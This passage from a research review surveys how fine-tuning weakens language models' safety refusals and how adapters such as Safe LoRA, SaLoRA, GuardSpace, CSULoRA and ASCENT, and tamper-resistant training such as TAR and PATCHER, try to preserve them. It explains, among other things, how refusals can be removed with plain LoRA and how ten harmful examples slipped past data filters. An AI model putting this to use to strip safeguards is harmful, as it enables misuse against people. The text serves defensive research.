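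A model seems able to recognize harm even when it doesn't refuse. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that an internal signal of harmfulness becomes clearer as a harmful answer gets longer. The signal is weak at ordinary tokens but strong when researchers insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn. Guo and colleagues saw something similar in their models, where fine-tuning had mostly cut the link between recognizing harm and refusing. The signal for refusal words still grew through the later layers, but the signal for compliant words grew more. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase halved the attack success rate without changing the weights.

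### Drifting back towards pre-training

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, explain the fragility by the amount of data behind each stage of training. They treat a language model as a way of compressing text, since a model that predicts a text well can also encode it in fewer bits. They then derive how much worse the model fits each of its earlier datasets when a little new data arrives. The loss of fit, Δ, is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the dataset, N:

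N₁ × Δ₁ ≈ N₂ × Δ₂

If the pre-training data were 10,000 times as large as the safety data, further training would damage the fit to the safety data about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pre-training data. Similarly, when two springs are joined end to end, the weaker one stretches further under the same force. The formula's derivation assumes that the model learns from all the datasets together, but real training uses them one after another. It also assumes a particular distribution of responses within each dataset, so the experiments are better evidence than the formula.

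In one experiment, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models in three stages and saved a copy after each stage. Training later copies on answers from earlier ones gave a lower training loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, but the gap was often small. Between the first and third copies trained on safety data, the gap was 1.3% for Llama 2 7B, 5.4% for Llama 2 13B and 15.9% for Llama 3 8B. The loss also depends on how predictable the target text is, so the earlier copies' answers may have been easier to imitate.

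Ji and colleagues tested the idea more directly in a second experiment, training Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe examples, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. The models that had seen the most safe examples started out safest but ended up less safe than the others. Their safety scores fell quickly at first and then levelled off, as they would if the models were settling near their pre-trained behaviour. The early fall was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pre-training. If the trend continued, safety training would become easier to undo as models grew, but the largest model in this comparison had only 7 billion parameters.

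The newer results fit this account only partly. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) uses it to choose training data, and identifies the examples that differ most from the model's own predictions as the most likely to trigger a return to pre-trained behaviour. Guo and colleagues ranked harmless examples by how far their gradients conflicted with safety, and found that the highest-ranked, the lowest-ranked and a random selection all broke refusals to a similar degree. These findings don't directly contradict each other, because the two papers used different measures. It is harder to reconcile the account with the finding that a few safety examples restored refusals in the damaged models. If those models had returned to their pre-trained state, restoring refusals should have taken about as much training as teaching them originally did.

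### Whether adding and removing refusals cost the same

In the two-dimensional example, adding and removing refusals take equally large updates, since S and −S are the same size. Real models come close to this when they already recognize harmful requests, and to that extent refusals are easy to add for the same reason they are easy to remove. Xue and Mirzasoleiman needed only a rank-1 adapter to teach refusals, and the quick recovery in Guo and colleagues' experiments shows that restoring refusals can be about as easy as losing them.

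Adding refusals takes far more information than removing them, even when both updates have the same rank. Suppose the example had twenty inputs, one for each of twenty kinds of harm. A developer would have to collect examples of all twenty kinds to find a suitable weight for each. The whole update would still have rank one, because the twenty weights all sit in the row that produces the refusal score. Someone who wanted to remove the refusals could set that row to zero, also a rank-one update, without knowing what the twenty kinds were.

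In experiments on real models, removing refusals has mostly generalized more easily than adding them. When Mou and colleagues patched a model against one group of jailbreaks at a time, many attacks still worked after the first round. By contrast, the adapter that removed Llama 2-Chat 70B's refusals also removed them for copyright requests, which its training had not covered. Removal generalized less well when Joad and colleagues erased directions taken from a single kind of refusal. It therefore needed some variety in its examples too, though far less than a developer needs to anticipate every harmful request.

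Removal also has the advantage of coming later. A published model's refusals have to withstand every later update, and a single successful attempt is enough to remove them. Ji and colleagues measured lower losses when training models back towards an earlier state, but the differences were often small, so they add little to this advantage.

### Whether LoRA is to blame

None of these explanations depends on adapters. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Tseng and colleagues (2026) found that harmful training gave an average StrongREJECT score of 0.81 with LoRA and 0.82 with full fine-tuning. Arditi and colleagues removed refusals without any training.

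LoRA may weaken refusals slightly less when the damage is accidental. Guo and colleagues found that it reduced the early loss of refusals during fine-tuning on harmless data, because it limited changes in the final layers. The benefit shrank as the training data grew.

Adapters make retraining cheaper. Full fine-tuning of a 70-billion-parameter model needs 1,120 GB of memory, which would fill fourteen 80 GB GPUs and cost $21 an hour at $1.50 per GPU-hour. That would put off some hobbyists but not a determined group. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 200 such GPUs, at $300 an hour, and people who know how to run them together. At that size, adapters save skilled work as well as money. Without LoRA, fewer people could afford to retrain such a model, but its refusals would be no harder to remove for those who could.

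## Adapters designed to keep safety during ordinary fine-tuning

Most people fine-tune a model to do a particular job, such as summarizing conversations or solving math problems, but doing so can unintentionally weaken its refusals. Since 2024, several research groups have redesigned LoRA to prevent this, mostly by limiting the directions in which an adapter can change the weights.

### How harmless training weakens refusals

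Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, measured how much ordinary fine-tuning accidentally weakened the safeguards of two safety-trained models. They tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service and Llama 2-Chat 7B with full fine-tuning at Meta's recommended settings. Each run made one pass through one of three public datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain ordinary instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. The models then received 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that OpenAI's and Meta's policies prohibit, and GPT-4 rated every response from 1 to 5 for harm. The table gives the percentage of responses rated 5 before and after training.

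| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2-Chat 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |
| LLaVA-Instruct | – | 0.0 → 18.8 |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own system prompt. The damage is much smaller than that from deliberate harmful training, where ten examples raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 1.8% to 88.8%. But it could easily go unnoticed. Qi and colleagues imagine a company that tunes a model into a tutor for high-school students, trusts the original safety training, and never tests the model's safety again.

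Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the loss of safety worse. Mixing refusals into the fine-tuning data helped only partly. Adding 250 safety examples to Alpaca lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning.

Newer models show the same weakness. In *ASCENT*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained adapters for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 30B on 2,000 examples from each of four harmless tasks. Attack success on JailbreakBench rose in all eight cases, from 24.0% to between 29.0% and 39.0% for Llama and from 25.5% to between 29.5% and 33.0% for Qwen.

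Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't always weaken a model's safeguards, though. In *CSULoRA*, Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026) found the effect so inconsistent across datasets and settings that they added harmful examples to their training data to produce it reliably. Many of the tests below also add harmful examples, so they measure protection against contaminated data as well as against accidental loss of safety.

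### Safe LoRA

Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, repair an adapter after it has finished training. The repair requires no data and no further training, only the weights of two versions of the same model, one aligned and one not. For most open-weight models, the chat version and the base version will do. The method treats each layer separately:

1. It subtracts the unaligned weights from the aligned ones, V = W_aligned − W_unaligned. The difference records how alignment training moved this layer.
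2. It builds a projection C from V and applies it to the adapter's update, ΔW. The result, CΔW, is roughly the part of the update that lies along directions in which alignment training moved the weights.
3. It computes the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW, treating each matrix as one long list of numbers.
4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, it replaces ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise it leaves the layer alone.

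A two-number update shows the arithmetic. Suppose the update is (3, 4) and alignment training moved the weights only along the first axis. The projection keeps the first number and drops the second, which gives (3, 0). The original has length 5 and the projection has length 3, so

similarity = (3 × 3 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 3) = 0.6

With a threshold of 0.7, Safe LoRA replaces the update with (3, 0). With a threshold of 0.5, it keeps (3, 4), including the part that points away from the alignment direction. The threshold therefore determines which layers Safe LoRA corrects, and each corrected layer gets the full correction. Hsu and colleagues reason that a layer with low similarity has moved furthest from what alignment training did, and so probably damages safety the most.

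There are two formulas for the projection. The exact one is

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

and the faster one, which Hsu and colleagues prefer, is

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the square root of the sum of V's squared entries. The fast version took 0.0086 seconds to compute against 2.17 seconds, and gave slightly better results. It is not really a projection. A projection multiplies each direction by either 1 or 0, but C multiplies the i-th direction of V by σᵢ²/‖V‖, where σᵢ is that direction's singular value. It therefore changes the size of the update as well as its direction, and some of its benefit may come simply from making the update smaller. The exact formula has a stranger property. If V is square and has an inverse, Ĉ works out to the identity matrix, which changes nothing, so the good results reported for it probably depend on how the software handled the inverse.

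The main experiments used rank-8 adapters on two attention matrices per layer. In the most realistic one, Llama 2-Chat 7B was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of dialogue summarization mixed with 100 harmful examples. Ordinary LoRA raised the summary score, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, from 34% to 50.7%, but it also raised attack success from 3.0% to 45.5%. Safe LoRA with a threshold of 0.35 corrected about 11% of the adapted matrices, which cut attack success to 8.8% and left the summary score at 49.8%. Without the harmful examples, attack success was 9.7% with ordinary LoRA and 3.9% with Safe LoRA, with no loss in summary score. Llama 3 8B needed corrections to about 35% of its matrices, which Hsu and colleagues attributed to its weaker alignment.

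Another of their results is weaker than it looks. They trained Llama 2-Chat on harmful examples alone and then corrected every layer. The corrected model's average harm rating was 1.055, against 1.058 for the original model, and its conversation quality was 6.34 out of 10, against 6.31. Attack success was 3.03% for both. Deleting the adapter, or removing nearly the whole update, would produce the same numbers.

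### Constraints built from harmful prompts

Li, Si and colleagues (2025), in *SaLoRA*, object that Safe LoRA depends on its settings and fails when a user can't get the base model. Their method instead uses about 300 harmful prompts paired with safe responses, and sets the constraint before training starts.

To see how LoRA changes a model's internal signals, they first trained a simple classifier on the activations of the original Llama 2-Chat 7B to recognize harmful prompts paired with safe responses. When they applied it to a model fine-tuned with LoRA, its accuracy dropped by more than ten percentage points at each layer. Fine-tuning had moved the signals that the model's refusals presumably relied on.

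SaLoRA tries to hold those signals still. It runs the harmful prompts through the original model, records each layer's outputs, and finds the 32 strongest directions among them. If the columns of U are these directions, the fixed safety module is

C = I − UUᵀ

where I is the identity matrix. During training, the layer's update is CBA instead of BA. Multiplying by C removes everything along the 32 directions, so whatever A and B learn, the adapter can't add to or subtract from the layer's output there. C itself never changes, and once training ends the program multiplies it into B, so the finished adapter runs like any other.

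With LoRA's usual starting values, SaLoRA did worse than ordinary LoRA on commonsense questions, probably because the module C also blocks part of the gradient. Li and colleagues therefore start A and B from the parts of the original weights most active on the new task, and subtract the adapter's initial contribution from the frozen weights so that the model starts out unchanged. With this change, a rank-32 adapter for Llama 2-Chat 7B averaged 62.3% on eight commonsense tests and gave harmful answers to 1.4% of test prompts, compared with 60.5% and 5.8% for LoRA. The preparation added about seven minutes to a three-hour run.

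The SaLoRA experiments also included four models trained on Alpaca at rank 16. The share of harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B rose from 1.4% to 11.7% with LoRA, and to 2.9% with SaLoRA. Mistral 7B answered 47.8% of the harmful prompts before this training, 82.5% after training with LoRA, and 31.7% after training with SaLoRA. But the safety module and the safety test both used prompts from AdvBench, which is repetitive, so the test prompts closely resembled those used to build the module.

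SaLoRA still allows an adapter to change how a layer responds to a harmful prompt, as long as the change avoids the 32 protected directions. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation*, set out to rule out any change at all. Their method, GuardSpace, works on a layer's inputs instead of its outputs. It collects the inputs X that harmful prompts produce at a layer and looks for directions that none of them use, known as the null space. A matrix P projects onto those directions, so PX = 0. The layer then uses the update BAP, and for the collected prompts

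(W′ + BAP)X = W′X

whatever values A and B take. (W′ is the original matrix, adjusted so that the model starts out unchanged.) If this holds at the first adapted layer, the next layer receives the same inputs as before, and so on up the network. The whole computation on those prompts stays as it was.

In the earlier example, a layer receives a request's harmfulness and its mathematical content. If the collected prompts use only the first input, P keeps only the second. The update (3, 4), which would have added 3 times the harmfulness plus 4 times the mathematical content to the layer's output, becomes (0, 4). It then adds 0 for a purely harmful request, (1, 0), and 4 for a purely mathematical one, (0, 1).

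A real layer may have no completely unused direction. Zhang and colleagues used 520 prompts, which at a dozen tokens each would give more than 6,000 input vectors in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. In that case the software has to treat rarely used directions as unused, and the guarantee becomes approximate. The guarantee also doesn't cover harmful prompts unlike those in the sample. With 120 prompts, the tuned model gave harmful answers 24.8% of the time, but with more than 220 the rate settled at 4% to 6%.

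GuardSpace also builds the starting values of A and B from the parts of the original weights that matter least on harmful prompts, but this contributes little to safety. On Llama 2-Chat 7B, removing these starting values raised the share of harmful answers from 3.6% to 5.2%, while removing the projector raised it to 52.0%.

Mixing some refusals into the training data is simpler than using GuardSpace and sometimes limits harmful answers just as well. When Zhang and colleagues tuned Gemma 2 9B on mathematics data that was 10% harmful, both methods held harmful answers to 2.8%, and the model scored 76.2% on GSM8K with the added refusals, compared with 70.2% with GuardSpace. On Llama 2, adding refusals left harmful answers at 17.6%, so these results don't establish whether it is a reliable substitute.

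### Shrinking the unsafe part of an update

CSULoRA, short for closest safe update, returns to Safe LoRA's starting point, the difference V between chat and base weights, but avoids its all-or-nothing correction. It finds the main input directions and the main output directions of V, then splits the adapter's update into four blocks. One block uses aligned directions for both input and output, two use them on one side only, and one uses them on neither. The method keeps the fully aligned block and multiplies every other block by

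1 / (1 + λ), where λ = E / (E_aligned + 0.05 × E_total)

E is the block's energy, the sum of its squared entries. The formula exactly solves a trade-off between staying close to the original update and penalizing whatever lies outside the aligned block. It shrinks a block more the larger its share of the update, and hardly shrinks small blocks.

Suppose the update is (3, 4) and the first axis is the aligned direction. The update's energy is 9 along that axis and 16 outside it, for a total of 25. Then λ = 16 / (9 + 1.25), or about 1.56, and the second component is multiplied by about 0.39. The corrected update is about (3, 1.56), whereas Safe LoRA would produce either (3, 0) or (3, 4).

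Marchenko Breneur and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B on 19,000 examples of following precise instructions, plus 1,000 harmful examples. Ordinary LoRA raised attack success from under 3% to 60.6% on Llama and 48.9% on Gemma. After the correction, the rates were 1.7% and 1.4%, slightly lower than before any training. Compared with ordinary LoRA, instruction-following was 3.8 points lower on Llama and 1.4 points higher on Gemma. Scores on a separate set of science questions held steady. Attack success was again measured by matching refusal phrases, and the training used one random seed.

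### Recalibrating as training proceeds

All the methods above measure the safety-related directions once, on the original model. Qi, Wang and colleagues argue that these measurements go out of date, since fine-tuning changes the model and may change which directions matter. Their method, ASCENT, measures the directions repeatedly. It is also meant to make the model safer, while the other methods are meant only to preserve its existing safety.

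ASCENT treats safety as a function S of the model's weights. S is the average safety rating that a second model, Llama Guard 3, gives the model's responses to harmful prompts. ASCENT uses 50 prompts to estimate the gradient G, which shows how a small change to each weight would change S. It then alternates between two operations.

The calibration step changes the weights to improve safety. The update with the largest predicted improvement, among those with rank at most r and size at most ρ, combines the r singular directions of G with the largest singular values, each weighted in proportion to its singular value. The experiments used a rank of 32.

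The task step is ordinary adapter training with a filter. The program measures how far the adapter's update moves along each of the 32 directions. If the movement cᵢ is positive, it should improve safety, and the program leaves it alone. If it is negative, the program reduces it to

cᵢ / (1 + λwᵢ²)

where wᵢ is the direction's share of the gradient's strength, scaled so that the squares of all 32 shares add up to 1. Safe LoRA and GuardSpace have no equivalent of this distinction, because they remove movement along a direction whether it would help safety or harm it.

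After 16 training steps, ASCENT merges the result into the weights and measures the gradient again. Qi, Wang and colleagues chose 16 because at that point the newly measured directions still had a similarity above 0.8 to the old ones on all four models and all four tasks.

Repeating the measurement helps, though less than the argument implies. On Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 30B, one calibration plus the filter cut attack success by an average of 20.2 points compared with ordinary fine-tuning, and recalibrating raised the reduction to 24.4 points. The filter's contribution is harder to explain. With λ set to 1, as in these experiments, it can at most halve a harmful movement, and it typically removes about 3% because the squared shares average 1/32. Yet in all eight comparisons, adding the filter to a single calibration recovered all the task performance lost to calibration.

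ASCENT has an advantage over its rivals because it trains for safety during the run. To test whether this fully explains its results, Qi, Wang and colleagues gave simpler methods the same prompts, judge and schedule. One of these methods, which alternated ordinary adapter training with periodic calibration, cut attack success by 13.6 points but lowered task scores by 6.6 points, while ASCENT raised task scores by 0.9 points.

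The safety test used JailbreakBench's 200 jailbreak examples but not its 100 harmless ones, so the results wouldn't show whether the method makes a model refuse too much. That could easily happen, since the method pushes the model towards safer responses every 16 steps, and earlier refusal-trained adapters had the same problem.

### The same methods in different hands

Several of these papers retest earlier methods, and those retests are a better guide to a method's reliability than the results in the paper that proposed it. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers, with the task score in brackets where there is one. The task is GSM8K for Zhang and colleagues and for Qi, Wang and colleagues, and instruction-following for Marchenko Breneur and colleagues. The last column gives the results for the method each paper proposes.

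| Test | Before tuning | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA | Proposed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues: Llama 2 7B, harmless data | 0.0 | 23.7 | 15.7 | 3.5 | SaLoRA |
| Zhang and colleagues: Llama 2 7B, harmless data | 2.4 (13.8) | 8.8 (24.6) | 8.8 (24.6) | – | GuardSpace 2.8 (26.0) |
| Same, 10% harmful data | 2.4 (13.8) | 56.0 (23.8) | 36.0 (23.6) | – | GuardSpace 3.6 (28.0) |
| Marchenko Breneur and colleagues: Llama 3.2 3B, 5% harmful data | 2.7 (73.6) | 60.6 (83.0) | 62.1 (80.9) | 40.6 (81.6) | CSULoRA 1.7 (79.2) |
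| Same, Gemma 3 4B | 2.5 (76.5) | 48.9 (84.4) | 4.0 (85.1) | 54.6 (85.0) | CSULoRA 1.4 (85.8) |
| Qi, Wang and colleagues: Llama 3.1 8B, harmless data | 24.0 (82.4) | 29.0 (86.0) | 26.5 (83.4) | 28.0 (83.2) | ASCENT 9.5 (86.6) |
| Same, Qwen3 30B | 25.5 (92.4) | 30.0 (96.0) | 27.0 (94.6) | 26.5 (93.2) | ASCENT 11.5 (96.6) |

Each paper that proposes a new method finds that it outperforms the older ones, which do much worse than their own developers reported. With the same data and threshold, Safe LoRA protected Gemma 3 4B almost completely but gave Llama 3.2 3B no protection. On harmless mathematics data, Safe LoRA's scores were identical to ordinary LoRA's, which suggests that no layer fell below the threshold.

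GuardSpace also did poorly when other researchers tested it. Zhang and colleagues found that training Llama 2 7B with GuardSpace to classify news articles left the model exactly as safe as before, even with harmful examples mixed in. But when Qi, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on harmless examples of the same task, the attack success rate rose from 24.0% to 37.0% with GuardSpace, only slightly below the 39.0% with ordinary training.

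Some of these failures may come from how the retests were set up. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues gave SaLoRA 64 safety examples instead of the original 300 or so, and GuardSpace's results show that a constraint based on too few prompts can work very badly. The safety tests and judges differ too. Even so, a user who runs one of these methods at its default settings can't count on the published protection.

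### Doubts about the safety directions

Safe LoRA and CSULoRA need an unaligned version of the model, but some developers release only the chat version. Hsu and colleagues partly solved this by fine-tuning the chat model on a few harmful examples to make a substitute, which worked about as well as the official base model. SaLoRA, GuardSpace and ASCENT instead use harmful prompts, which are easy to find in public test sets.

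More fundamentally, the difference between chat and base weights may be a poor measure of safety. It includes every change the developer made to turn a text predictor into an assistant, and most of those changes have nothing to do with refusing. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues call it only a proxy, possibly mixed with other learning. Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that safety does not occupy a separate part of the weights supports this doubt.

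In *You Snooze, You Lose*, Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of adapters for fields such as medicine and law, one with safety examples in its training data and one without. They treated the difference between the two adapters in each pair as the correction that would make the unsafe one safe. These corrections pointed in almost unrelated directions from one field to the next. This suggests that no single direction measured in advance can repair every adapter.

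The paper's method trains a neural network on such pairs and uses it to convert unsafe adapters published by others into safer ones. It cut the average attack success rate from about 70% to 13% and kept about 88% of the adapters' specialist knowledge. It also worked on 12 of 14 adapters from a public repository. Each base model needs its own converter.

The objection is weaker against Safe LoRA than it seems. Arazzi and colleagues started from base models that had never learned to refuse, so their adapters had to supply all the safety training. Safe LoRA starts from a chat model and only has to avoid damaging the safety training already there. Nearly unrelated directions are also common in spaces with so many dimensions, and two quite different changes to the weights can have the same effect on refusals.

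### Tasks that need large changes

Any constraint on an adapter could block something the task requires. The risk should be small for sorting news articles and larger for reasoning, where a model may have to change how it works through a whole problem. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They trained four models on science questions with written reasoning and compared the most accurate ordinary adapter with the safest and the most accurate versions of Safe LoRA. Each cell gives accuracy followed by the percentage of harmful answers.

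| Model | LoRA | Safe LoRA, safest | Safe LoRA, most accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 55.4 / 10.8 | 46.3 / 6.0 | 47.4 / 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.1 / 3.6 | 67.7 / 3.3 | 69.9 / 6.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.3 / 14.2 | 76.8 / 8.3 | 76.8 / 8.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77.7 / 5.7 | 67.8 / 6.6 | 75.9 / 9.7 |

Both Llama models lost accuracy with every version of Safe LoRA. For Llama 3.1 8B, the safest version reduced harmful answers by 0.3 points but lowered accuracy by more than six points. Qwen3 8B became both less accurate and less safe. Only Qwen3 4B improved in both accuracy and safety.

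GuardSpace and ASCENT matched or beat ordinary LoRA on mathematics in most of their developers' tests, but those tests used light training. ASCENT's runs lasted 80 steps at a learning rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶, an eightieth of SaLoRA's, so the adapters had little chance to change much. Even the science answers in the Canadian study averaged only about 340 tokens, much shorter than the working that reasoning models produce. None of these experiments covers the long training that turns a chat model into a reasoning model. Adding a small safety adapter after the reasoning training is the better-tested choice for that case.

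### Safety scores that depend on ability

Vishnubhotla and colleagues wrote their June 2026 paper mainly to criticize how researchers measure the accidental loss of safety during fine-tuning and the remedies for it. They argue that most studies choose the learning rate, rank and number of passes more or less arbitrarily, whereas a real user would choose whatever gives the best results on the task. Safety figures are of little use if they describe a model nobody would deploy. They therefore trained each of the four models on five datasets with four adapter settings, measured accuracy after every pass, and tested safety on 1,840 harmful prompts.

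Some apparent losses of safety were losses of ability. A model trained on multiple-choice questions learned to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for harmful help. Such answers are harmless, but Llama Guard 3 labelled many of them unsafe. After this training, Qwen3 8B's measured rate of harmful answers rose from 6.8% to 35.8%. Safe LoRA reduced it to 18.3%, at least partly by restoring the model's ability to write sentences.

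Harmful answers usually increased during the first one or two passes through the data, then decreased, while accuracy kept rising. By the fifth pass, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe on average as before training, and Qwen3 4B was safer. Users would normally keep that last, most accurate version. The original 2023 figures and SaLoRA's results on Alpaca both come from a single pass, so the models may have been tested when they were near their least safe.

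The choice of test could even reverse the conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B was safer than the original model on one set of harmful prompts and less safe on another. A judge that counted compliance generally gave higher figures than one that counted harmful content, because an answer that isn't a refusal can still be harmless.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend choosing settings by task accuracy first, and checking that the model still writes coherent text before trusting any safety score. The advice is sound, and it weakens many of the comparisons above. But ordinary fine-tuning can still reduce safety by accident. In ASCENT's tests, it improved the models at their tasks and raised attack success in every case. A second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed closely with the first on the other methods' responses. The Canadian study tested only one protective method, Safe LoRA,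 on models of up to 8 billion parameters. It also used only the harmful prompts from XSTest, so it can't show whether models began to refuse harmless requests.

### Who can use the protection

These methods work only if the person running the training wants to keep the model's safeguards. That protection is enough for a company tuning a model for its own customers. The company can add one of the methods to its training code, test the result, and mix refusal examples into the training data instead if the method fails.

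A hosted fine-tuning service controls the training, so it can apply a constraint even to customers who don't want one. When a fifth of the training data was harmful, GuardSpace held Llama 2 7B's rate of harmful answers to 2.4%, compared with 60.0% for ordinary LoRA. Such a constraint would be a useful addition to data screening, which can miss attacks. In 2023, Qi and colleagues raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from zero to 87.3% with ten examples that none of the filters they tried had flagged. But a customer could also design data to get around a known constraint, and Hsu and colleagues accept that attackers may find ways past theirs.

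Someone who has downloaded the weights and wants to remove the refusals can run ordinary LoRA, leaving out the projection that Safe LoRA adds to training or the matrix P that GuardSpace adds. Arazzi and colleagues likewise don't claim that their converter stops a publisher who designs an adapter to defeat it. For refusals to survive deliberate attempts to remove them, the developer would have to build resistance into the weights before releasing them.

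## Training open weights to resist tampering

Some researchers try to make open-weight models resist harmful fine-tuning by giving them extra training before release. This supplements ordinary safety training, and most methods simulate the attack in some form.

### Why developers would act before release

Before release, the developer still controls the training and needs to add tamper resistance only once. This then helps protect every later copy, including those that users fine-tune carelessly.

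Resistance can be useful without being permanent. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, don't try to stop anyone willing to spend a significant fraction of the cost of pre-training, because that person could train a model with no safeguards at all. This sets an upper limit on how much resistance is worth having. For Llama 2-Chat 13B, pre-training cost thousands of times as much as removing the refusals. Making removal more expensive, even if it still cost far less than pre-training, would shut out some people who can afford it today. Developers also have a legal reason to make their models resistant, because they have a duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm. Tamirisa and colleagues warn that developers could become liable if malicious users can easily adapt their models to cause such harm.

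This argument is weaker because people can share modified weights, so only one person has to do the extra work of removing the safeguards. Tamirisa and colleagues expect attackers to succeed eventually, and they regard such safeguards as a supplement to other measures.

### Rehearsing the attack

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), the method Tamirisa and colleagues developed, simulates harmful fine-tuning and adjusts the model until the simulated attacks fail. It starts from a model with an ordinary safeguard and repeats this cycle:

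1. Copy the current weights and fine-tune the copy on harmful data for 64 steps.
2. Measure how unsafe the copy has become, and compute the gradient that would make it safer.
3. Discard the copy and apply that gradient to the original weights.
4. In the same update, apply a second gradient that preserves the model's general ability.

If θ stands for the original weights and attack(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack, TAR looks for the θ that minimizes

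λ × average of L_safety(attack(θ)) + L_retain(θ)

The average covers several kinds of attack, and λ sets how much resistance matters relative to ability. L_retain combines the usual next-token loss on ordinary text with a penalty for changing the model's activations on that text.

The third step approximates the gradient. Computing it exactly would require tracing how a change in the original weights affects all 64 updates, which is impractical for a model with billions of parameters. TAR instead treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights and assumes that a change that improves the attacked copy will also improve the original. TAR measures safety at intervals during each simulated attack, so one 64-step run serves as several shorter ones.

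The choice of safety loss mattered a great deal. When Tamirisa and colleagues trained a model to raise the attacker's loss, it learned to make that loss jump at the start of an attack, but the loss soon fell again. Training for high entropy on dangerous subjects, which pushes the model toward giving every possible next token the same probability, worked better and kept the attacker's loss high throughout the simulated attack.

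The main experiments concern knowledge rather than refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3 8B to withhold expert knowledge of biosecurity, chemical security or cybersecurity, then ran 24 or 26 fine-tuning attacks on each. These attacks typically lasted 500 steps, about eight times as long as the simulated ones. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice questions, where guessing would score 25%. It includes LLMU for comparison, which had the lowest accuracy after attack of the four other methods in these experiments. General knowledge is accuracy on the unrelated parts of MMLU.

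| Subject | Undefended | TAR before attack | TAR after attack | LLMU after attack | General knowledge, undefended → TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 35.2 | 61.3 | 67.3 → 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 27.1 | 44.3 | 68.2 → 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 28.6 | 41.3 | 68.2 → 60.7 |

After the attacks, the TAR models did little better than guessing on two of the three subjects. TAR also lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 points. Raising λ from 1 to 4 increased resistance, lowering biosecurity accuracy after attack from 39.9% to 35.2%, but it also lowered general knowledge from 62.5% to 54.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning still worked. Training the biosecurity model on economics texts raised its economics score from 59.7% to 64.7%, while its biosecurity score rose by only two points.

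TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. Tamirisa and colleagues used the DPO loss as the safety loss, to keep refusals more likely than harmful answers after an attack. After five harmful fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded against the TAR model 63.9% of the time on average, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary Llama 3 8B. But TAR also made the model easier to jailbreak before any tampering, with a success rate of 31.4% instead of 14.7%, and lowered its conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

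Tamirisa and colleagues report that the finished models also varied in how well they withstood LoRA. Every simulated attack in the knowledge experiments had updated all the weights. They expect developers can fix such gaps by simulating the attack in question. When they added a two-stage attack that had broken an earlier version, biosecurity accuracy after attacks of that kind fell from 58.7% to 29.7%. But this only works for attacks the developer knows about before release.

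### Limiting the first harmful step

Booster, which Tiansheng Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, simulates a single harmful step instead of 64. Let h(w) be the model's loss on harmful answers at weights w, which is low when the model would readily write them. Let g be the gradient of h, and s the size of the simulated step. Booster trains the model with

loss = loss on refusals + λ × [h(w) − h(w − s × g/‖g‖)]

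The bracket measures how much one harmful step would lower the harmful loss. If the step would lower it from 2.0 to 1.6, the bracket is 0.4, which adds 4 to the training loss when λ = 10. If the step would lower it only to 1.95, the penalty is 0.5. Training therefore moves the model towards weights from which a harmful step lowers the harmful loss only slightly.

For a small step, the bracket is roughly s‖g‖, so Booster in effect shrinks the harmful gradient near the released weights. This should help most when an attacker trains briefly, or when a customer's ordinary data includes a few harmful examples. It gives little assurance about the hundredth step, because by then the weights have moved to a region that the simulation never reached. An attacker can also take larger steps.

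### Scaling up the simulated attacks

An obvious improvement is to simulate longer attacks, but a fresh one for every training update soon becomes too expensive. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a June paper mainly from Tsinghua University, proposes simulating a long attack once and reusing it many times. Its method, PATCHER, fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps on

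loss = ½ × (loss on refusals at θ + δ) + ½ × (loss on refusals at θ)

so that the model learns to refuse both as it stands and with the attack added to its weights. PATCHER repeats this for 15 rounds and simulates a new attack in each. That makes 4,500 attack steps alongside 15,000 training steps. A fresh 300-step attack for every training step would take 4.5 million.

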